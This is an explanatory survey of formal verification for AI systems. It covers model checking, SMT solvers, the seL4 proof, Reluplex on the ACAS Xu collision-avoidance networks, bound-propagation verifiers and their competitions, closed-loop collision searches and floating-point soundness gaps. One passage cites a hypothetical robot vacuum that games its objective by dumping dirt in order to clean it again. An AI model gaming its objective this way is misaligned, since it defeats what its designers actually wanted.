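# Formal methods and guaranteed safe AI: from verifying neural networks to verifying behaviour in the world

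## Formal methods and the case for applying them to AI

Formal methods are techniques from computer science for describing hardware and software mathematically and proving things about them. Chip designers use them routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs in device drivers, communication protocols and security code. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to ask whether the same techniques could give assurances about AI systems. Guaranteed safe AI is the proposal that an AI system should come with a quantitative, checkable guarantee of safety relative to a model of the world. It borrows its structure from formal methods.

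The core activity of formal methods is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment, E, which covers the system's surroundings and how they can behave; and the property to verify, Φ (phi), which is the specification. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it finds that S does not, it usually provides a counterexample, a concrete run of the system in which Φ fails. Some tools support a positive result with a certificate, a proof object that a small, trusted program can check.

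For example, a crossing has two traffic lights, one for the north–south road and one for the east–west road. Each light is red or green, a sensor on each road detects waiting cars, and time moves in ticks. S is the controller's rule: a green light turns red at the next tick, and a red light turns green if a car is waiting on its road and the other light is red. E is the traffic, which can arrive on either road at any tick and in any pattern. Φ is the requirement that the two lights are never green together.

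The rule is unsafe, even though neither light changes to green unless the other is red. If both lights are red and cars arrive on both roads at the same tick, each light meets its condition and both turn green. Testers could easily miss this counterexample if cars seldom arrive together. One repair is to give the north–south road priority, so that the east–west light turns green only if nobody is waiting north–south.

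### Searching, solving and proving

Model checking determines whether Φ holds by exhaustive search. Four yes-or-no facts describe the crossing (two lights, two sensors), so there are sixteen possible states. A model checker starts with both lights red, follows every tick that S and E allow, and records each new state until it finds no more. For the repaired controller, it reaches twelve states. The other four are those with both lights green, so Φ holds.

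To run such a search, a program needs Φ in a language it can process. The usual choice is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. If n means "north–south is green" and e means "east–west is green", then Φ is G ¬(n ∧ e), where G means "always", so the two directions are never green at the same time. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis credit Amir Pnueli with the idea of using temporal logic to reason about programs that run without end. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Queille and Sifakis in France, turned this idea into an automatic verification method in the early 1980s. Before that, verification mostly meant writing proofs by hand in the style of Floyd and Hoare, and even a short program could need a long proof.

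Temporal logic also helps show what a specification leaves out. A controller that keeps both lights red forever satisfies Φ. To rule it out, we can add a second requirement that whenever a car is waiting, its light eventually turns green. The repaired controller fails this requirement, because a steady stream of north–south cars can keep an east–west driver waiting forever. Making the roads take turns would fix that, provided E includes the assumption that a waiting car stays until its light changes. Requirements that nothing bad happens are called safety properties, and requirements that something good eventually happens are called liveness properties.

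Exhaustive search is limited by the number of states. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles it, and n components with m states each can have mⁿ states in total. A hundred crossings like this one have about 10¹²⁰ combinations, whereas Emerson and colleagues say that listing states one by one works comfortably up to around a million. Researchers have spent much of the field's history trying to get round this limit. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan found that a compact kind of formula could represent a huge set of states. Engineers also use abstraction, which removes details from the model that have no bearing on Φ. These methods work well on many real systems, but the worst case remains intractable under standard assumptions about the difficulty of computation.

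Underneath many verification tools sits a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula of yes-or-no variables and searches for values that make it true. Let p and q mean that a car is waiting north–south and east–west, and let n′ and e′ be the lights one tick later. The original controller is then:

n′ = ¬n ∧ ¬e ∧ p

e′ = ¬n ∧ ¬e ∧ q

We ask the solver whether n′ and e′ can both be true. It returns the earlier counterexample, with n and e false and p and q true. The repair adds "∧ ¬p" to the second line. Now n′ requires p to be true and e′ requires it to be false, so no solution exists. Since the lights start red and no tick can turn both green, Φ holds at every tick, and we have proved this without listing any states. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver extends this method to constraints that mix logic with arithmetic, such as "the light has been green for eight seconds and the car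 is within twenty metres". Reluplex, an early verifier for neural networks, builds on this kind of solver.

Theorem proving is the most laborious approach and the most general. A person constructs the proof with the help of a program called a proof assistant, and the result can cover systems with infinitely many states, or a crossing with any number of roads. Proof assistants are themselves large pieces of software and can contain bugs. In the family that includes Isabelle/HOL, every step has to pass through a small core of code, so a bug elsewhere may stop the user from finding a proof but can't get a false one accepted unless the core is also faulty.

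### What a large proof covers

The best-known product of this approach is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle/HOL in *seL4* to prove that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave only in ways that an abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop, or suffers a buffer overflow caused by a user program. The proof puts no limits on what user programs may do, whether by accident or out of malice.

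The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and general groundwork. Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements that stay true through every operation, as "not both green" does at the crossing. The kernel needed more than 150 of them. The work also found 144 defects in the C code, after ordinary use and a port to another processor had already found 16.

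seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the proofs depend on. The hardware must be correct, devices must not overwrite the kernel's memory, and some unverified code must work as intended: about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, some 1,200 lines that run at start-up, and the management of memory caches. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. In 2009 the proofs also assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors a separate tool now proves that the compiled code matches the C. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but release notes from seL4 (2026) record a critical crash in cache maintenance, which the proofs assume is correct.

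Klein and colleagues concede the cynic's point that a proof of this sort only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third of the size of the code and much easier to reason about. Later work proved that the specification also enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *seL4* (2026), Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, accepts that checking the specification in this way can never be complete, because what people expect of a system is informal and so can't be the subject of a proof.

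Heiser says the proof is now well over a million lines long, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It still covers only configurations that run on a single processor core. Effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, which is a strong reason to verify small systems. Coverage is still expanding, though. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification project, proved the correctness of a version for real-time systems in June 2026 and completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August.

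AI has meanwhile made proofs easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This Φ specifies much less than seL4's. Almost any program should avoid crashing, but a full specification has to come from someone who knows what the program is for. As proofs become easier to produce, the other two inputs, E and Φ, increasingly look like the harder part.

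### From kernels to cars

For AI, the difficulty lies in those two inputs. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark point out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016, first printed in 2015) that ordinary software runs on a fixed and known machine, while a robot acts in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. A theorem about such a robot has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". It can be true but useless if the assumptions fail in the real world or the requirements are wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It does best by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

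Seshia and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford wrote the first version of their paper for a workshop in 2016, revised it in 2017 and published a journal version in 2022. They name five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building computational engines that are capable enough, and designing systems that are correct by construction. They propose one principle for each challenge in the 2017 version and three for each in the journal version. Most of their examples concern self-driving cars.

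Their advice on specification has the widest consequences. To verify the part of a car's software that recognises pedestrians in the classical sense, someone would have to define which of all possible arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody can do that. They suggest instead specifying the behaviour of the whole car: while it is moving, it keeps at least a minimum distance from every object. With v for speed, d for the distance to the nearest object and d_min for the required minimum, this is G (v > 0 → d ≥ d_min). The formula does not refer to pedestrians or to any component that uses machine learning.

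Working at this level also separates errors that matter from those that don't. If a detector mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, the car may still brake, but if it misses someone five metres ahead, the car could hit them. The learned component still needs its own requirement for testing, and here the authors would accept a "likely specification" inferred from examples of behaviour. They also want specifications that return a number as well as true or false. For example, the margin d − d_min is the distance in metres by which the car met or missed the requirement. Such numbers bring formal specification closer to the cost and reward functions of machine learning.

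This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the problem of perception. Φ concerns true distances, and the car has only the distances that its sensors and networks report. Proving Φ therefore requires a model of how far those reports can be from the truth, so the problem of detecting pedestrians becomes part of the model. This is still an improvement, because engineers can at least investigate how wrong the detector can be and in what conditions, whereas they can't do the same for a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels. Φ is also not a full account of good driving, since a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it, just as the crossing with two permanent red lights satisfied the first requirement.

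The environment, E, is also hard to model. The seL4 proof could let user programs do anything because they reach the kernel only through a narrow interface that the kernel controls. In a proof about a car, however, if E lets other drivers do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car, and the verifier will keep producing counterexamples that no engineer can use. If E rules out such behaviour, the guarantee doesn't cover cases where a driver does swerve. It may not even be possible to list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. Models of human drivers learned from data help, but they depend on the quality of the data, and Seshia and colleagues want the model itself to represent the remaining uncertainty.

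Their answer is to start from S and Φ, find a set of assumptions A about the environment that is sufficient for Φ to hold, and have the car check A while it drives. For instance, a safe following distance might rest on the assumption that the car in front brakes no harder than some limit, and the car behind can measure that braking. Ideally A would be as weak as possible, so that it holds in the most situations. But sensors must be able to check it quickly, and a human driver may need an explanation when it fails, so designers may have to accept a stronger A that fails more often. In 2017 they had managed to extract such assumptions only in simple cases. A warning may also come too late, because by the time the car has measured braking beyond the limit, the gap may already be too short. A useful monitor therefore needs some margin, and the car needs a safe way to respond to the warning.

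If a system learns, S may change after the proof. Deep networks are hard to model even once training has stopped, so the authors call for abstractions (simpler models that a verifier can handle) and for learning systems that explain their predictions in a form suited to formal analysis.

The engines face a harder limit, because verification is in general undecidable for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. No algorithm can answer every case. An alternative to proof is to search for failures by minimising the margin d − d_min over simulated drives. A negative value is a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system is safe. Engineers can feed the failures back into training. For that purpose the authors favour randomised methods that generate test cases constrained to be legal, to resemble real ones, and to vary in a controlled way.

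Correct-by-construction design would build the requirement in from the start. In the version Seshia and colleagues favour, a learner proposes a component, a second program searches for a counterexample, and the learner uses the counterexample to try again. The repair to the traffic lights followed the same loop, with a person in the learner's place. For self-driving cars, however, they expect full synthesis to be difficult, if not impossible, because verification is undecidable in most instances and the environment is so hard to model. For these cars, they recommend combining proofs at design time with checks and recovery at run time. In one such arrangement, Simplex, a simple controller that engineers have verified backs up a complex one that may go wrong.

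## What has been proved about neural networks as functions

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so researchers can prove things about it without modelling roads or drivers. They usually ask whether every input in a given set produces an output that satisfies one or more linear inequalities. Here S is the network, E is only the set of allowed inputs, and Φ is the inequalities.

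Local robustness is the most common example. An image classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest-scoring label. Suppose it labels a photograph "cat", and we allow every pixel value to change by up to a small amount ε. The network is locally robust at that photograph if "cat" still has the highest score for every image these changes can produce. Verifiers usually build the score comparison into the network as a final layer, so they only have to check whether a single number, f(x), is positive for every allowed x. Local robustness is an open-loop property because it concerns one run of the network.

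### Why the problem is hard

Each node in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of earlier values and applies max(0, x). If the sum is positive, the ReLU is active and passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If we knew which ReLUs were active, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard methods could settle the question quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

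Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, by running the network on it, but that a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem hard. Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three yes-or-no variables or their negations, and the task is to make at least one of the three true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

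1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

This equals 1 if any of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the values of the clauses, and the formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal the number of clauses. Since the network's inputs are real numbers, the proof also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this doesn't work, because it also admits ½. It can be replaced with x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

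Some stronger hardness results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and results that relied on it lost that support, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and it is still unknown whether P equals NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically give a fast network verifier, because translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can make the problem much larger.

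### How Reluplex works

Reluplex is an SMT solver that extends the simplex method with special rules for ReLUs. Simplex is a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable within its limits. It starts with values that may break some limits and repairs them one at a time. It does this with updates, which change a variable's value, and pivots, which rearrange the equations so that the solver can change a variable it previously had to calculate from the others.

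Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out. It lets them disagree for a while, and repairs the mismatch in the same way as a broken limit. The paper illustrates this with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. Let p and q be the values entering the ReLUs, and P and Q the values leaving them. The equations are p = x, q = −x and y = P + Q. Can an x between 0 and 1 produce a y between 0.5 and 1? Every variable starts at 0:

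1. y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. y no longer equals P + Q, so it raises P to 0.5.
3. P no longer equals max(0, p), so it raises p to 0.5.
4. p no longer equals x, so it raises x to 0.5.
5. q no longer equals −x, so it lowers q to −0.5. Q is 0, which is already correct.

Everything now fits, and the answer is yes, with x = 0.5. Reluplex never had to consider the active and inactive cases separately.

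Repairs sometimes keep undoing each other, so once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, treating the ReLU first as active and then as inactive. It also tightens the limits on variables as it goes, and a ReLU needs no split if these limits show that its input must be positive. In the tests below, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

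The method is sound (it never declares a false property proved) and complete (given enough time, it proves every property that holds). The program's results are less certain because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but left a full guarantee for future work.

### The aircraft networks

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests the Reluplex algorithm on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had been using a lookup table of over two gigabytes, which might have been too large for certified aircraft hardware. The networks take up less than three megabytes.

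Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can stay on course. The other four are "weak left" and "weak right", which are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right", which are turns at 3 degrees per second.

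| Property | Networks | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 (proofs only) |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3 |
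| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
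| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 6 |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on 5. Almost all the refutations concerned property 2, whose specification was at fault. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real error. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

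These properties are narrower than their short descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the aircraft are flying almost directly at each other, each at over 950 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, so the proof rules out an absurd answer but doesn't show that a turn would come in time. None of the ten properties guarantees that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other, and researchers later found cases in which such aircraft collide.

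As a method, though, Reluplex was a clear advance. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. In a test on eight simple problems about two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per problem, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three within about a second but timed out whenever it had to split cases.

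Reluplex could also prove local robustness, but the time needed rose steeply with the size of the region around the input. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when the region extended 0.01 from the input and about four hours when it extended 0.1. Proving robustness for all inputs at once requires comparing two copies of the network, which Reluplex could do only for small networks.

### Bounds instead of exact values

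The leading verifiers now use a different method, bound propagation, which carries limits through the network layer by layer to compute a lower bound on the output. If that bound is positive, so is f(x), but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, the most successful of these verifiers.

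For example, a tiny network takes an input x between −1 and 1, passes it to two separate ReLU nodes, and outputs their difference, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The output is always 0, but a verifier that treats the nodes separately can't establish this. We want the verifier to prove that y > −0.25.

The crudest method uses intervals. Each node outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is too low because the calculation doesn't account for both nodes depending on the same x.

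CROWN keeps that connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a node's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. A lower limit on y needs the lower line for the first node and the upper line for the second, which the network subtracts:

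y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 = (α − ½)x − ½

With α at 0 or 1, the worst x makes this −1, no better than the limit from intervals. With α = ½, x cancels out and the limit rises to −½. In larger networks, α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which adjusts them in small steps to raise the limit. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so a poor search makes the limit less precise but never unsound.

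A limit of −½ still doesn't prove that y > −0.25, so the verifier turns to branch and bound. It splits a node into an active case and an inactive case, computes a limit for each, and keeps splitting any case that remains unsettled. Splitting both nodes gives four cases:

| First node | Second node | y | Limit if x can be anything in [−1, 1] | Term added | Limit with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
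| active | active | 0 | 0 | none needed | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | none needed | 0 |
| active | inactive | x | −1 | −βx | 0 |
| inactive | active | −x | −1 | +βx | 0 |

The last two cases are impossible, since x would have to be both negative and not negative. But ordinary bound propagation ignores these conditions and lets x range from −1 to 1, which brings back the limit of −1. β-CROWN enforces the conditions with multipliers β ≥ 0. It subtracts βz for each node split as active and adds βz for each node split as inactive. The extra term is zero or negative for any input that satisfies the split, so a lower limit on the new expression is also a lower limit on y. If an input violates the split, the term is positive and cancels the false minimum. In the third case, x − βx with β = 1 is 0 everywhere. All four limits are now 0, which proves that y > −0.25.

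Linear programming can enforce splits too, but it is slow and hard to run on GPUs. β-CROWN runs well on GPUs, and Wang and colleagues report that it is up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming. In the worst case, though, the verifier may have to split every node.

Later refinements reduce the number of splits. In the example, the first node's active case means that x ≥ 0, so the second node must be active too and needs no split of its own. If the verifier ignores this and keeps assuming that the second node's input can be anything from −1 to 1, splitting only the first node leaves a limit of −½. Clip-and-Verify, a technique the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, uses what each split implies to tighten limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can cut running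 time by over half on a controller-stability problem. The team has also added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the limits further, and ways to split functions other than ReLU.

### The annual competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and failing to answer scores zero. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points.

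In 2025, seven tools competed. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, α,β-CROWN got full marks.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 instances in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 out of 2,400 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It solved 3,164 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one incorrect result. Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points and no incorrect results. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

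Three tools solved all 186 aircraft instances within the limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex needed 50 hours for one of these instances. Splitting seems to account for much of the progress. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searched for counterexamples and then used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

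Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proofs are harder to check because the tools don't yet have to supply certificates. The organisers hope to require certificates eventually, and for now they include some problems with known answers and others with counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

### What verifiers can handle now

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 in each aircraft network. But how hard a network is to verify depends more on the number of ReLUs that could be either active or inactive than on the number of parameters, and the number of such ReLUs tends to grow with the set of allowed inputs. In some of the VGG16 instances only one pixel can change, and another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but just two inputs.

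The limits are clearer for image robustness. The competition's certified-training benchmark uses six classifiers trained to be provably robust. One correctly labels 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. α,β-CROWN proved that it labels 66.0% correctly even if every colour value shifts by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand shifts of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. About 5% of the 60,000 checks across the six networks timed out, even with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

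Other benchmarks cover error limits for networks that speed up database searches, and the physical constraints on a power grid. Two come closer to testing behaviour over time by building a model of a controlled system into the network. In one, tools must prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. A second small network approximates how the quadrotor moves, so the proof applies to that approximation and not to a real aircraft.

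Verification is much further from handling frontier language models. The competition's benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, has two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. They were kept shallow and narrow because verification is so difficult. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about two million times as many. Duong, Le and Nguyen's *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, is a step towards verifying large models of this kind.

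One benchmark concerns chatbot safety. A language model turns a sentence and each of its paraphrases into a list of 30 numbers, and the task is to determine whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right label everywhere in a box drawn around those lists. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a paraphrase that nobody thought of could fall outside the box.

Faster verifiers alone would not close this gap. A chatbot runs the network many times to produce an answer, and each run adds a word or part of a word to the input for the next. Nobody knows how to write a linear condition on the network's outputs that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, just as nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

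## What happened when verified parts were tested in use

Each of Reluplex's proofs about the aircraft networks concerns a single advisory. Whether two aircraft collide depends on how the network and its surroundings affect each other over time, which makes it a closed-loop property. The network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, the turn changes the distance and angle to the intruder, and a second later the network runs again on the new numbers. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) combined the prototype networks with a simple model of flight and tried to prove that the aircraft would never collide.

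The environment model makes the task as easy as it reasonably could be. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies in a straight line. Both aircraft keep a constant speed. Real conditions are harder, so a proof of safety in this model would only be a first step. But if a collision happens in the model, a noisy sensor or a slow pilot can't be the cause.

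### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran count it as a collision if the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. An encounter begins with them more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range. Most encounters end harmlessly, so instead of following all of them forwards, the program starts from the collisions and works backwards:

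1. It divides all possible collisions into small cells, according to the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds, the latest advisory, and whether one aircraft is climbing or descending towards the other. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier states and discards any in which they would have given different advice.
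4. It repeats the process from the states that remain. If a trail leads back to more than 60,760 feet, there is a route from a normal start to a collision. If every trail dies out, there isn't one.

A cell contains infinitely many states, and a network might give different advice in different parts of it. Bak and Tran avoid this problem by modifying the system to round the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network, so one run gives the advice for a whole cell. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few inputs, but a proof covers only the rounded system. If the search finds a collision, the program replays it on the original networks. If the aircraft miss each other there, the program makes the grid finer and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually gives either a proof for the rounded system or a real collision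 in the original.

### Steering back into danger

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and aircraft guided by the original networks collided too. In one case, the intruder approached at 1,113 feet per second while the aircraft using the system flew at 140. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slower aircraft couldn't get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

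In a more worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second comes up behind an aircraft flying at 114, which has already cleared the intruder's path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if neither turned. But after seven seconds the system tells the slower aircraft to turn right, and it keeps giving that instruction until the two are 254 feet apart. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without them. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

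The way the system represents angles may have caused a third collision. As the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although its actual direction had barely changed. At that moment the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and the aircraft later collided. None of the ten properties that Reluplex checked would have exposed this.

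Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, or about 680 to 820 miles per hour. This time the proof succeeded, after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes on a large server. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and they found a collision at 964 feet per second using the original networks.

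The successful proof has two gaps even within the simple flight model. It covers only the rounded version, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second could cross the entire 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

For comparison, they ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, with a hundred batches for aircraft at the same altitude and a hundred for aircraft whose altitudes were converging. A batch found 17.07 collisions on average in the first case and only 0.07 in the second, or about seven in 150 million. The simulations also missed the more surprising collisions:

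| Collisions found | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Same altitude: fastest speed of own aircraft | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Same altitude: slowest speed of intruder | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Converging altitudes: fastest speed of own aircraft | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

These figures don't measure how often real aircraft would collide, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, and real traffic isn't evenly distributed. The networks were also an early prototype. But the system was meant to work across that range, and it doesn't, even with perfect sensors.

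### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Closed-loop verification has its own annual competition, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, including a car keeping its distance from the one in front, a quadrotor, a pendulum on a cart and a docking spacecraft. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons each, far fewer than the largest networks in VNN-COMP.

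These tools mostly work forwards in time, computing at each step a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach. To guarantee this, the set has to be slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target for 40 seconds. Simulations suggest that it does, but the set computed by one tool, CORA, grew uncontrollably. Nobody has solved this benchmark in full, although another tool, JuliaReach, proved that the spacecraft stays below the limit when the range of starting speeds is halved.

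One benchmark is a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. The pilot has some choice about how hard to accelerate, and the specification should hold for every choice, but the tools simplified the problem by fixing the choice in advance. With medium acceleration, they proved the system safe for ten seconds from two of the four starting rates of descent and found violations for the other two. With the most dangerous permitted acceleration, they could prove safety for only one of the four.

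Whether a controller passes verification can also depend on a small detail of the environment model. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time. A fourth, immrax, found that the controller fails, because immrax models it as adjusting its output continuously rather than every twentieth of a second. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

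The list of solved and unsolved problems was almost the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach had become much faster on several of them. Closed-loop verification therefore needs ways to keep errors from building up over time, as well as ways to handle larger networks.

### Exact arithmetic and real computers

A proof can fail to carry over even when there is no environment to model. Most verifiers prove things about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the difference with a short sum:

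2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. But the common double-precision format can't store 2⁵³ + 1, because the next number it can store after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. A computer that works from left to right and rounds down gets 2⁵³ from the addition and then 0 from the subtraction. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A format with more digits would give 1 in either order.

A network does many additions, and their order, which affects rounding, depends on the processor, the software and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can also change from one run to the next. The deployed network therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof, or several such functions.

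Szász and colleagues show that the difference can be large. They tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on networks designed to behave differently on different computing systems. Every verifier approved at least one network that misbehaved when deployed. Some of these tools carefully account for their own rounding errors, but that makes them sound only for the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help unless the deployed network also used it.

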